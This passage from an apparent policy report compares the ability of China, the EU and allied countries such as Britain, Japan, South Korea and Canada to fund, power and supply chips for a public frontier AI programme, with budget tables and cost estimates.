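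The chip fund shows both the waste and the persistence of Chinese technology policy. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained its head, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of the company that ran its investments. In 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence to Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, whose chip businesses the fund had supported. In Wuhan, a private chip venture with local government backing and a planned cost of 128 billion yuan collapsed before it made any chips. The government replaced the fund's managers and in 2024 started its largest round yet, though a scandal on this scale might well have ended an American programme.

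Local competition also wastes money. When Beijing names a priority, dozens of provinces and cities build for it at once. The IMF thinks this competition has driven innovation and growth but has also led to overinvestment, duplicated projects and domestic trade barriers. AI is following the same pattern. In November 2026 a Communist Party publication warned about data centres built without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026). A central programme could reduce the duplication if it took over some of these sites.

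Sudden changes of policy are a more serious risk. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The following July the government banned companies from making a profit on tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. The IMF says such crackdowns have damaged business confidence. A state laboratory would be less exposed than a private company, but it would depend on private suppliers. The government could also ban a subject that the laboratory's researchers had been allowed to study.

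The leadership will also change. Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, is 73 and has no declared successor. A programme that started in 2027 would end when he was in his nineties. The United States will hold five presidential elections in that time, on known dates and under settled rules, though any of them could bring in a government hostile to the programme. China may have only one or two changes of leader, but it has no reliable procedure for them. A programme closely tied to Xi would be very safe while he ruled but hard to protect after he left.

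### Plenty of power, too few chips

Electricity supply would not limit China. It used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, over twice as much as the United States, and it adds generating capacity faster than any other country. Goldman Sachs forecast that the power capacity of Chinese data centres would grow by 30% in 2025, to 30 gigawatts. The middle programme's 1.1 gigawatts would hardly be noticeable. Running the large programme's nine gigawatts continuously would use less than 1% of the country's electricity.

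Chinese chips would need more power for the same work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in 2025 that Huawei's largest AI system used 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's GB200 racks. At that ratio, the large programme would need about 20 gigawatts, which China could still supply.

China's access to foreign chips keeps changing. Restrictions seemed to be easing during 2026, and in August Nvidia began shipping its H200, a 2023 chip, to China. Chinese companies also rented more advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, but in November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on this remote access. Z.AI has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that its main releases could take more than a year instead of six months, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to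 domestic chips* (2026). Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers.

A government programme would have even less access than these companies. American officials are more willing to license chip sales to a Chinese online retailer than to a Chinese national laboratory, which they would assume was working for the army. Any central programme should therefore plan to use only Chinese chips.

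Huawei is the main supplier. IDC (2025) put its Ascend chips at 27% of the AI accelerators in the Chinese market in 2024 and expected 40% by the end of 2025. Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. Rhodium says supplies from SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's chips, have risen this year.

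The 910C has about four-fifths of the rated speed of an H100. If Huawei met its 2026 target, its output would equal about 480,000 H100s, less than half of the cluster that the Centre for Future Generations proposed for Europe. If each programme matched the computing that its budget would buy at American prices, and replaced it every four to five years, the small programme would need about a third of that output every year, the middle one around three-quarters, and the large one about six times that output.

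These comparisons are crude because Chinese output will grow and rated speed is a poor guide to how well thousands of chips work together. But they suggest that the small programme is feasible now, while the middle one would use most of Huawei's best chips, which companies also need. The large programme would have to wait several years for new factories. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only ASML makes, and Chinese firms have struggled to produce enough of the fast memory that AI chips require.

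Industry executives and analysts also doubt that Chinese chips will catch up with Nvidia's. If they don't, a Chinese laboratory would pay more than its American rivals for each new generation of models, and the gap would grow. Catching up would give China the most secure programme, because every other country outside the United States would still depend on American designs. A twenty-year horizon favours China because it gives a steady buyer time to help the chip factories improve. A guaranteed order for several hundred thousand chips a year might do more for Chinese manufacturers than another round of subsidies.

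### How a central programme would probably work

In 2023 the Communist Party created the Central Science and Technology Commission to set priorities across ministries, which no single ministry had enough authority to do. The commission could run a national programme by naming a goal, putting one laboratory in charge and telling state companies what to contribute.

Several state-backed laboratories could host the programme. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is the most obvious choice for work on domestic hardware, because in 2021 it helped Huawei train a language model with 200 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 2,048 Ascend chips. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also build and publish models. The telecoms operators could run the data centres, and Huawei could supply the chips and engineers who know how to use them.

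However, the most capable Chinese models come from companies, so the programme would need their researchers. Beijing can influence these companies without taking them over. According to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), ByteDance is giving domestic chips a larger share of its 2026 budget partly to follow the government's wishes. The government could persuade companies to lend staff or share computers in the same way. Pooling private resources would therefore be easier than in the United States, where it would take emergency powers.

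Choosing a single national team could be a mistake. DeepSeek became a leading laboratory with hedge fund money and its own research agenda, and a committee choosing one team in 2022 would probably not have picked it. The most likely arrangement is therefore a shared national computing system used by several competing teams, some in state laboratories and some in companies, with a separate secure site for military work. That would suit the small and middle programmes. The large programme would require the state to decide who gets most of the country's AI chips, and companies that lost theirs would fall behind in products that people pay for.

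### The cooperation organisation in Shanghai

China offers AI cooperation to other countries separately from any national laboratory. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and warned an audience largely from developing countries that AI could become a monopoly. The proposal offered training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

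Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to create an independent intergovernmental body in Shanghai that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The organisation is outside the United Nations system (Caixin Global, 2026), though the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. The signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China became the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

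Like CERN, the organisation is a treaty body with its own headquarters, but its published aims do not include a shared laboratory or shared chips. China says it will concentrate on practical partnerships and on building skills in poorer countries. A government that cannot afford frontier research may benefit more from free models and trained engineers than from a small share in a distant laboratory. China gains users for its technology and supporters for its views on regulation, probably for a tiny fraction of the cost of even the small programme.

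The treaty body already has members and a headquarters, so it could later expand by adding a computing centre. Many of its members have no other invitation to take part in advanced AI research. But China would have to supply most of the money and nearly all of the chips, and its own companies already cannot get enough chips.

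## The European Union's ability to pay

The EU's economy is slightly larger than China's, but the EU's own budget is only about 1% of its economic output, while governments in the EU spend about half. A programme funded from the EU budget would have to share that 1% with farm subsidies and regional aid, which many governments regard as their own money.

### One budget every seven years

The EU's long-term budget sets spending limits for seven years, and both the European Parliament and all 27 governments have to approve it. The EU has no general power to tax and must balance its budget. Most of its income comes from the member states, which pay in proportion to their national income, and most of the rest comes from customs duties. A new source of income needs every government's approval and then ratification in every country.

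This system is fairly safe for a programme that already has a place in the budget. The yearly budgets have to stay within the seven-year limits, so opponents rarely get a good opportunity to cancel a programme halfway through. The EU has paid for Galileo, its satellite navigation system, and for its share of ITER through three long-term budgets in a row. An AI programme running from 2028 to 2047 would also depend on three. With a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have an 86% chance of lasting, compared with 36% for an American programme. The European odds are probably worse in practice, because any of the 27 governments can demand savings in return for its vote, although the usual danger is a smaller budget rather than cancellation.

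If governments cannot agree on a new budget in time, the EU treaty extends the spending limits from the last year of the old one. This would not help fund a new laboratory, and it would give existing programmes only limited help because the laws behind most of them expire at the end of 2027.

### The budget for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. Almost €590 billion of this was for "competitiveness, prosperity and security", the part that would have to pay for an AI programme. That part included a new European Competitiveness Fund for digital technology, defence, clean industry and health, as well as €175 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

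EU leaders met on 26 November 2026 to settle the seven-year budget but ended the talks without a deal early the next morning. António Costa, president of the European Council, had proposed €1.78 trillion, about 10% less than the Commission wanted. His plan would cut the competitiveness part by about 16%, according to *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding* (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026). Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, still found the total too large, while President Macron of France called the cuts a "strategic mistake". Spain and Italy wanted more for farming and regional development. Denmark, Sweden, Belgium and Austria, which all want a smaller budget, boycotted some of Costa's small-group meetings in protest at the format, according to *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

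An AI programme is poorly placed to win money in this budget dispute. Germany and Finland want the EU to give priority to competitiveness, but they are among seven countries pressing for a smaller budget. The 17 governments that call themselves the Friends of Cohesion would accept a bigger budget, but mainly to protect farm and regional funding. A finance minister can calculate fairly precisely what a cut in farm aid would cost the country, whereas nobody knows who would gain from a laboratory that has no site yet. In the previous negotiation, leaders reached a deal in July 2020 partly by cutting the Commission's proposed research programme by about a seventh.

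Leaders will try again on 17 and 18 December, though Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt that they will agree by the end of the year. Macron says he could not conclude the talks close to the French presidential election in April and May 2027, so his successor would take over the talks in the second half of the year. One candidate, Marine Le Pen, says she would halve France's net contribution, according to Zhu and colleagues. A laboratory that needs money in January 2028 might therefore not get its first budget until weeks before it opens.

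At the late-November exchange rate of about $1.09 to the euro, the small programme would cost €4.6 billion a year, the middle one €11 billion and the large one €92 billion. The table compares these costs with the yearly average of each budget.

| Compared with | Yearly average | Small (€4.6bn a year) | Middle (€11bn a year) | Large (€92bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU budget, Commission's proposal | €284 billion | 1.6% | 3.9% | 32% |
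| EU budget, Costa's proposal | €254 billion | 1.8% | 4.3% | 36% |
| Competitiveness part, Commission's proposal | €84 billion | 5.5% | 13% | 109% |
| Competitiveness part, Costa's proposal | about €71 billion | 6.5% | 16% | 130% |
| Horizon Europe, Commission's proposal | €25 billion | 18% | 44% | 370% |

The EU budget could pay for the small programme if leaders wanted it. The medium programme would need a decision at the highest level, because otherwise it would take almost half of the research programme's money and turn most of Europe's scientists against it. The large programme would cost more than the Commission proposed for competitiveness, research and security combined. No plausible reallocation within the EU budget could pay for that, so the money would have to come from national governments or borrowing.

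### What Germany, France and Italy could add

If member states shared the cost in proportion to output, Germany would pay about 24%, France 16% and Italy 12%. The debt and spending figures below are approximate and refer to 2025.

| Country | Public debt (share of output) | Public spending | Share of small programme | Share of middle programme | Share of large programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
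| Germany | 64% | €2.2 trillion | €1.1bn | €2.6bn | €22bn |
| France | 116% | €1.7 trillion | €0.7bn | €1.7bn | €15bn |
| Italy | 137% | €1.1 trillion | €0.5bn | €1.3bn | €11bn |

Even the large programme would take only about 1% of each country's public spending, and Germany alone could fund the small one with 0.2% of its public spending. But much of that spending goes to pensions, health care and interest, and a research minister controls very little of the rest. Germany's share of the large programme would be about equal to its research ministry's total spending.

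EU fiscal rules limit how much governments can add to their spending. The basic limits are a deficit of 3% of output and debt of 60%. Since a reform in 2024, each government above either limit has had to agree with the EU on how fast its spending may grow over four to seven years. If its debt is above 90% of output, the plan must reduce that debt by an average of one percentage point a year. A French or Italian government that joined an AI programme would therefore have to save the same amount elsewhere or raise taxes. This would be a minor difficulty for the small programme, but the large one would be harder to fund. France's share of it would be about half a percent of output, and France already ran a deficit of more than 5% in 2025. Disputes over the French budget brought down prime ministers in 2024 and 2025.

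Germany has more room and the best European example of binding multi-year funding. In March 2025 its parliament changed the constitution to allow a €500 billion infrastructure fund, financed by debt and spread over twelve years. Germany's share of the middle programme would be about 6% of what that fund can spend in an average year. A later government would struggle to abolish the fund but could easily spend the money on railways instead of AI, so an AI programme would need its own protected share.

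The rules are more generous for defence. Since 2025 governments have been able to request permission to exceed their spending limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for four years to fund extra military spending. That gives France and Italy a reason to describe an AI laboratory as a defence project. Doing so would be a mistake for a programme that wanted to publish openly or include neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland, and the four-year exemption would cover only the first set of chips.

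### What is on offer now

The largest sum now available for AI computing is for gigafactories. In July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid to build seven of them, with €10 billion of public money, and said it hoped private investors would add another €20 billion. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the AI data centres now in the EU's network of 19. The Commission wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

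The €30 billion looks too small to pay for seven gigafactories. At the prices in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, with its power requirement corrected, the 100,000 chips planned for each site and the buildings for them would cost nearly €7 billion. Seven sites would cost about €48 billion, and €30 billion would pay for four. Bidders may use cheaper chips or install them in stages, but either would leave Europe with less computing capacity in 2028.

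The €10 billion is also a single payment, enough to fund the small programme for about two years. Private investors will want to rent out the chips to recover their money. If the public sector received computing time in proportion to its third of the cost, it could use about 230,000 chips, more than half the number the Centre for Future Generations wanted for its laboratory. But the chips would be spread across seven sites, and nobody has yet promised to replace them when they wear out or become outdated.

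Nineteen member states are also pursuing a joint industrial AI project. In such projects, each government subsidises its own companies from its national budget under a plan that the Commission approves, and most of the money goes to firms developing products. The project could help build up suppliers for a laboratory, but it does not create a common fund to run one.

On 3 December Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that eight large European firms would work together on AI. Mistral, the French AI developer, and ASML will build computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Another 80 companies have presented about 30 projects, together worth more than €3 billion. The average of around €100 million per project is useful for industrial software but far too little for a frontier model.

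The most ambitious promise is the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which the Commission proposed on 25 November, one day before the budget summit. The fund would buy stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, and would make larger and riskier investments than existing EU schemes do (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave a target of €50 billion, but the announcement on the Commission's website, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*, gives no figure. *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026) points out that the fund's size depends on the EU budget, which leaders failed to agree on two days after the proposal.

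The plan aims to attract six private euros for every public one. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, calculates that the public share would be about €7 billion, which would fund the small programme for eighteen months. The EU has asked for a lower ratio from investors in a similar fund, the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission (2026) finished setting up in August. According to the Scottish Rural Network, the Commission is providing €1 billion of that fund and private institutions the other €4 billion.

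Even with the full €50 billion, the fund would be no use to a public laboratory. Like China's venture capital fund, it would buy shares, and the laboratory would have none to sell. The fund could buy part of Mistral, which might do more for European AI than a new institution would, but Mistral would still answer to its other shareholders and need customers.

### What happened to earlier promises

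In 2018 the EU set out to attract €20 billion of public and private investment in AI over three years, and then €20 billion every year. Gupta recounts that the Commission's monitoring service estimated EU investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion, less than half the yearly target. The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reported in 2024 that the EU "so far had little success" in developing its AI industry. The gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020.

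Semiconductors followed a similar course. The Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in 2022, aimed to raise Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The auditors concluded in April 2025 that this was "very unlikely". The Commission was forecasting 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. The EU managed only about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of the roughly €86 billion the act was supposed to bring in, and the rest depended on decisions by governments and companies. Intel, for instance, gave up its planned factory in Magdeburg three months after the auditors' report, although Germany had promised the company almost €9.9 billion.

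The Chips Act attracted €80 billion of investment by the Commission's count, but this barely changed Europe's share of the chip market because other countries were also subsidising chip factories. An AI programme would face the same difficulty, since its competitive position would depend on how much American and Chinese laboratories spend.

Gupta also finds successes. The EU's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, delivered its machines, and Europe's capacity to make batteries grew about two hundredfold, mostly in factories owned by Asian manufacturers. Gupta concludes that the EU does well when it buys the asset itself or guarantees a market, and badly when it relies on private investors. That favours a public laboratory that owns its computers over a fund or a subsidy. The evidence is a little thin, because the biggest EuroHPC machines cost hundreds of millions of euros, less than a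 tenth of what an AI gigafactory would. Managing a purchase ten times as large is different work, though much of it is ordering more of the same equipment.

Galileo suggests what could happen if private money fails to appear. Companies were originally meant to pay two-thirds of the cost of putting the satellites in orbit. By 2007 negotiations with them had collapsed, and governments had to choose between cancelling the system and paying for it themselves. They paid, largely with unspent farm money, and Galileo has offered services since 2016. The rescue added €2.4 billion to the EU's bill over several years. A similar rescue of the gigafactories would need up to €20 billion, when there are already several claims on any spare money.

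### Borrowing together

In July 2020 EU leaders agreed that the EU could borrow up to €807 billion (in current prices) for recovery from the pandemic, to fund grants and loans to governments. Over twenty years, the small programme would cost about 11% of that amount, the middle one 27%, and the large one more than twice as much.

Joint borrowing appeals to France and Italy because debt the EU takes on to fund grants does not count as theirs under the fiscal rules. It would also suit the programme, because a new government in one country could not take back its share once investors had bought the bonds and the money was in a dedicated fund.

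The pandemic fund was hard to arrange even in an emergency. All 27 countries had to ratify a higher limit on their contributions, which took until May 2021. Germany's constitutional court accepted it the following year, partly because the borrowing was limited in time and amount and tied to the pandemic. Borrowing for a laboratory meant to run for decades would be harder to defend on those grounds. The EU also has to start repaying what it borrowed. The Commission's budget proposal reserves about €24 billion a year for this, more than twice the cost of the middle programme. Merz says the EU should take on no new debt.

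A less demanding method is for the EU to borrow money and lend it to member governments, which must repay it. The EU did this for weapons purchases in May 2025, setting up €150 billion of loans under an emergency clause that does not require unanimity. A similar scheme for AI would spare governments the work of raising the money and give Italy a lower interest rate than it gets on its own. But the loans would count as national debt, Germany would gain almost nothing because it already borrows at low rates, and using the same clause would require arguing that falling behind in AI is an emergency.

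### Paying without all 27

Willing governments can also go ahead without the others. At least nine EU member states can use a procedure in the EU's founding treaties called enhanced cooperation, in which the participants normally pay, or they can sign a separate treaty, as CERN's members did.

The seven governments behind the European Future AI Initiative account for nearly two-thirds of the EU's output. The small programme would cost them about 0.04% of their combined output and the middle one 0.09%, so a coalition of this size could easily afford either. The large one would cost about 0.75%, almost the share of American output that NASA spent at the peak of Apollo. Willingness to spend is a greater obstacle than lack of money. In November, seven governments, four of them also in the AI initiative, committed about €2 billion between them to a new European Investment Bank fund for growing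 companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026). That would cover five months of the small programme.

Lending to Ukraine has already tested how long governments will pay while others stay out. The EU arranged a €90 billion loan for 2026 and 2027, with no financial obligations for the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia. When the Commission proposed up to €45 billion more in November, Merz refused to repeat the arrangement. Zhu and colleagues report that he made Germany's support for the whole seven-year budget depend on all 27 countries sharing the cost. Hungary's prime minister, Péter Magyar, wanted to let the willing countries proceed without the others again.

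An AI programme has an advantage here because it can exclude countries that do not pay. Every EU country benefits if Ukraine holds out against Russia, including those that paid nothing, but a laboratory can reserve its computing time, jobs and models for members. It loses this advantage if it gives its models away. The coalition would then need some members-only benefit, such as first use of the computers, to keep its larger payers from asking Merz's question a few years later.

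### The European Investment Bank

The European Investment Bank can lend large sums without waiting for a new EU budget, and it borrows cheaply because the member states back it. Stanciuc reports that the bank aims to mobilise €70 billion for European technology by 2027. Because the bank expects to get its money back, it can help a laboratory pay for something earlier, but governments still have to provide the money in the end.

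That would still help to buy chips. With a five-year loan at 3%, the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory could spread the €18 billion for each new set of chips into payments averaging about €3.9 billion a year, including €0.3 billion in interest. Members would have to promise their contributions for at least as long as the loan lasted, as CERN's members do in practice. The bank might hesitate to lend the whole amount at once, because €18 billion is close to a fifth of what it lends in a typical year and old AI chips are poor collateral.

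### Power and chips

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a European Commission report cited by Associated Press. On Epoch AI's figures, paying triple the American price would raise a data centre's total yearly cost by only 14%. The small programme would then lose at most an eighth of its computing capacity, an unwelcome loss but not one that would decide whether to build it.

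Connecting the machines to the grid is a bigger obstacle. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's AI future, estimates that European AI data centres will have around 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, about 5% of the world's total. The small programme would need extra capacity equal to a quarter of that, the middle one more than half, and the large one, at nine gigawatts, over four times as much. If companies build most of what they have announced, Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, over a third of it in France. Even then, its share of the world total would be slightly above 5%, because other regions are building just as quickly.

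A programme could save years by choosing sites that already have strong grid connections. Europe 2031 suggests old industrial areas in Germany and Poland, some of which have gigawatt-scale connections, and regions with steady low-carbon power, such as the Nordic countries and France. This would narrow the choice of host before political debate began.

The seven gigafactories alone would need 700,000 American-designed chips, and Europe will not have a substitute soon because the Chips Act has failed to reach its target. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens plan large chip design centres, but these will concentrate on AI for cars, aircraft and robots. Europe does have ASML's lithography machines, and Europe 2031 assumes that a more ambitious Europe would use its position in the supply chain to obtain more American-made chips. This leverage is strong but dangerous to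 use, because ASML's machines contain American parts and a trade dispute would hurt European buyers long before it stopped American factories that already have their machines.

The need for chips also limits how the EU can raise money. One of the five new revenue sources in Costa's budget plan is a tax on digital services, and large American technology companies would pay much of it. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, warned that the tax could provoke Washington. It would be an obvious way to fund a European laboratory, but the US government is the most likely to retaliate, and it also decides whether the laboratory gets its processors.

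## Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and other allied countries

Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea depend on American processors as much as the EU does. Each could afford the small programme alone, but not the large one. Together with the EU they have a bigger economy than the United States, which is why several proposals call for them to build frontier AI jointly.

| Country | Output in 2026 ($ trillion) | Public debt (share of output) | Small ($5bn a year) | Middle ($12bn a year) | Large ($100bn a year) |
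|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.3 | about 100% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 199% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 2.3% |
| Canada | 2.4 | about 110% | 0.21% | 0.50% | 4.1% |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 46% | 0.26% | 0.62% | 5.2% |

Japan is better off than its debt ratio suggests. Almost all its debt is in yen, and its central bank holds 48% of the government's bonds, according to Pereira's *Big economies, bigger bills*. Canada's debt is also less of a burden than it seems, because its public pension funds own large financial assets.

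### Britain and Japan

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of projects that its predecessor had announced, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, because nobody had budgeted for them. The following June it revived the plan for an Edinburgh supercomputer, promising up to £750 million. British departments get budgets for three or four years at a time, which is better than the American system, but a government with a majority in Parliament can reverse almost any of its predecessor's plans.

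Britain's current plan, from 2025, provides about £2 billion for AI over four years and aims to expand public research computing twentyfold by 2030. That would give researchers the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, a tenth of what the Centre for Future Generations proposed for its European laboratory. The small programme would cost about £3.7 billion a year, a sixth of the £22.6 billion that the government plans to spend on research in 2029–30. Britain could afford that if ministers made it a priority. The middle programme would take two-fifths of the research budget, so it would need new money.

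Britain has two unusual assets, Google DeepMind's London headquarters and the government's AI Security Institute. The institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has more experience of testing frontier models than almost any other public body. A British programme would have the best chance of leading the world by concentrating on safety research. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should also promote cooperation among countries of its size.

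Japan has promised far more public money. In November 2024 its government announced at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030, with roughly ¥6 trillion in grants and research contracts and the rest in investments and loan guarantees. This averages about $9 billion a year, nearly twice the cost of the small programme. However, much of the money is for chip factories, especially those of Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that hopes to start mass-producing advanced chips in 2027. Parliament still has to approve the money each year.

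Noetra, a company that develops models for robots and factories, is the closest thing Japan has to a national AI laboratory. A state research agency selected it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested in it, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Noetra plans to release a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Its planned computer will have about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. That is only 7% as many chips as in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, which uses the older GB200s.

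Japan could afford the small programme and, with some effort, the middle one. Its government has moved away from its target of a budget surplus before interest, so it is willing to spend. But lenders are charging it more, with the yield on ten-year government bonds reaching about 3.12% in October, the highest since 1996. The average bond has more than nine years left to run, so higher rates will raise the government's interest bill only slowly, but most of the increase would arrive during a twenty-year programme.

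### South Korea and Canada

South Korea has the strongest public finances of the four, largely because of AI. Demand for its memory chips has raised growth and tax revenue so much that the IMF now expects government debt of 46.1% of output this year, 8.3 points less than it forecast in April, according to The Korea Times' *IMF lowers Korea's gov't debt forecasts on improved tax revenue prospects* (2026). The IMF expects debt to be 51.3% of output in 2031. The country's current-account surplus (roughly, what it earns abroad minus what it spends there) should reach 18.8% of output this year, up from 6.5% in 2025, according to 김's *IMF, 韓 성장률 3.3%로 상향* (2026).

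South Korea's government AI budget for 2026 is about 10 trillion won, or $7 billion, more than the small programme would cost. It covers activities ranging from training courses to factory automation. A separate National Growth Fund is to provide 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) over five years for AI, chips and other industries, half of it from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private investors. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the country, around 50,000 of them for public projects.

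South Korea also has a competition to build national models. The government chose five teams in 2025 and drops the weakest at each stage. According to Brookings, Epoch AI's list of notable models includes four Korean models from the first half of 2026. For all of 2025, the list had eight from South Korea, 35 from China and 59 from the United States. The Korean models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones, but no other ally has produced comparable results with so little money.

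South Korea could pay for the small programme out of its existing AI budget, and for the middle one while the chip boom lasts. The IMF warns that disappointing AI profits could cause investment to collapse, and South Korea would be among the first countries to suffer. Its government would then be short of money just as chips and researchers became cheaper. Politics is another risk, because presidents serve a single five-year term and research budgets can change abruptly. President Yoon Suk Yeol's government cut research spending by about 15% in 2024, and his successor has since raised it to a record.

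Canada has promised much less. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for AI computing: up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms buy computing time. The total, about $1.4 billion, would fund the small programme for less than four months. The 2025 budget announced another C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that.

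Canada could afford the small programme, but the middle one would cost half a percent of national output, which is hard to imagine given how cautiously the country has spent so far. Its best contribution to a joint programme would be electricity. Quebec and other provinces have plentiful hydroelectric power, whereas Japan and South Korea import most of their fuel and British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world. Canada also trained or employed many of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

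Canada is moving closer to Europe. On 30 October 2026 Canada and the European Union (2026) announced an alliance that includes joint work on computing infrastructure, data and AI models. The alliance does not commit either side to a shared laboratory or a budget. Prime Minister Mark Carney is also seeking associate membership of the EU, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing ‘associate’ EU membership* (2026).

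### India and the Gulf states

India's economy is almost as large as Britain's, at about $4.1 trillion, and growing much faster. Its public debt is 83.1% of output, below the world average, but Pereira reports that interest takes 39.7% of the central government's revenue. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. The small programme would cost twenty times as much per year. India would gain more from joining a shared programme than from starting its own, and it could contribute many engineers.

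The Gulf states are the only allies for which money would hardly be a problem. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest oil and gas income, together manage more than $4 trillion, so the large programme would cost about 2.5% of their assets each year. They also have cheap energy and rulers who do not face elections. Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus that is meant to reach five gigawatts.

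They need American permission to fill it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, under strict security conditions. That is less than a tenth of the number in the Centre for Future Generations' plan. War is another risk. The IMF expects output in the Middle East and Central Asia to shrink by 0.3% this year, and insurers and partners will be wary of putting billions of dollars' worth of chips within range of Iranian missiles. European governments that want a laboratory to be accountable to voters may not want an absolute monarchy as its largest funder.

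### The case for a partnership

In June 2026 these countries learned how quickly they could lose access to American models. Anthropic had just offered Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users of Mythos and of Fable, its more limited public version (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

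Abecassis and colleagues, who include Bengio and Holger Hoos, had warned of such a cut-off in November 2025. They argue that the bridge powers must otherwise either rely on foreign AI, which gives its suppliers a way to put pressure on them, or limit their use of it and fall behind economically and militarily. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and conclude that no bridge power can close the gap alone.

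Their memo compares four ways for such a country to get frontier AI:

| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind, and the supplier can restrict access | No | Cheap at first, but creates lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | More than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back national champions | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly, though foreign investors may take large stakes | Expensive for each country |
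| Form a multinational partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes, because members share the cost |

The partnership is the only strategy that does well on all three criteria, but it is also the only one nobody has tried, so the comparison sets the known faults of three existing strategies against hopes for a fourth. The memo is also inconsistent about open models, which anyone can download and run. The comparison puts them more than six months behind, but elsewhere the memo says some are only three months behind in certain capabilities. The case for an expensive partnership is much weaker if members can get nearly the same thing free after three months.

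Abecassis and colleagues adapted their comparison from *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), which reached a less favourable conclusion. *Airbus for AI* includes a row for research consortia, with "CERN for AI proposals" as an example, and rates them as uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making products and limited access to capital. Abecassis and colleagues omit that row and add the multinational partnership, citing CERN as a precedent.

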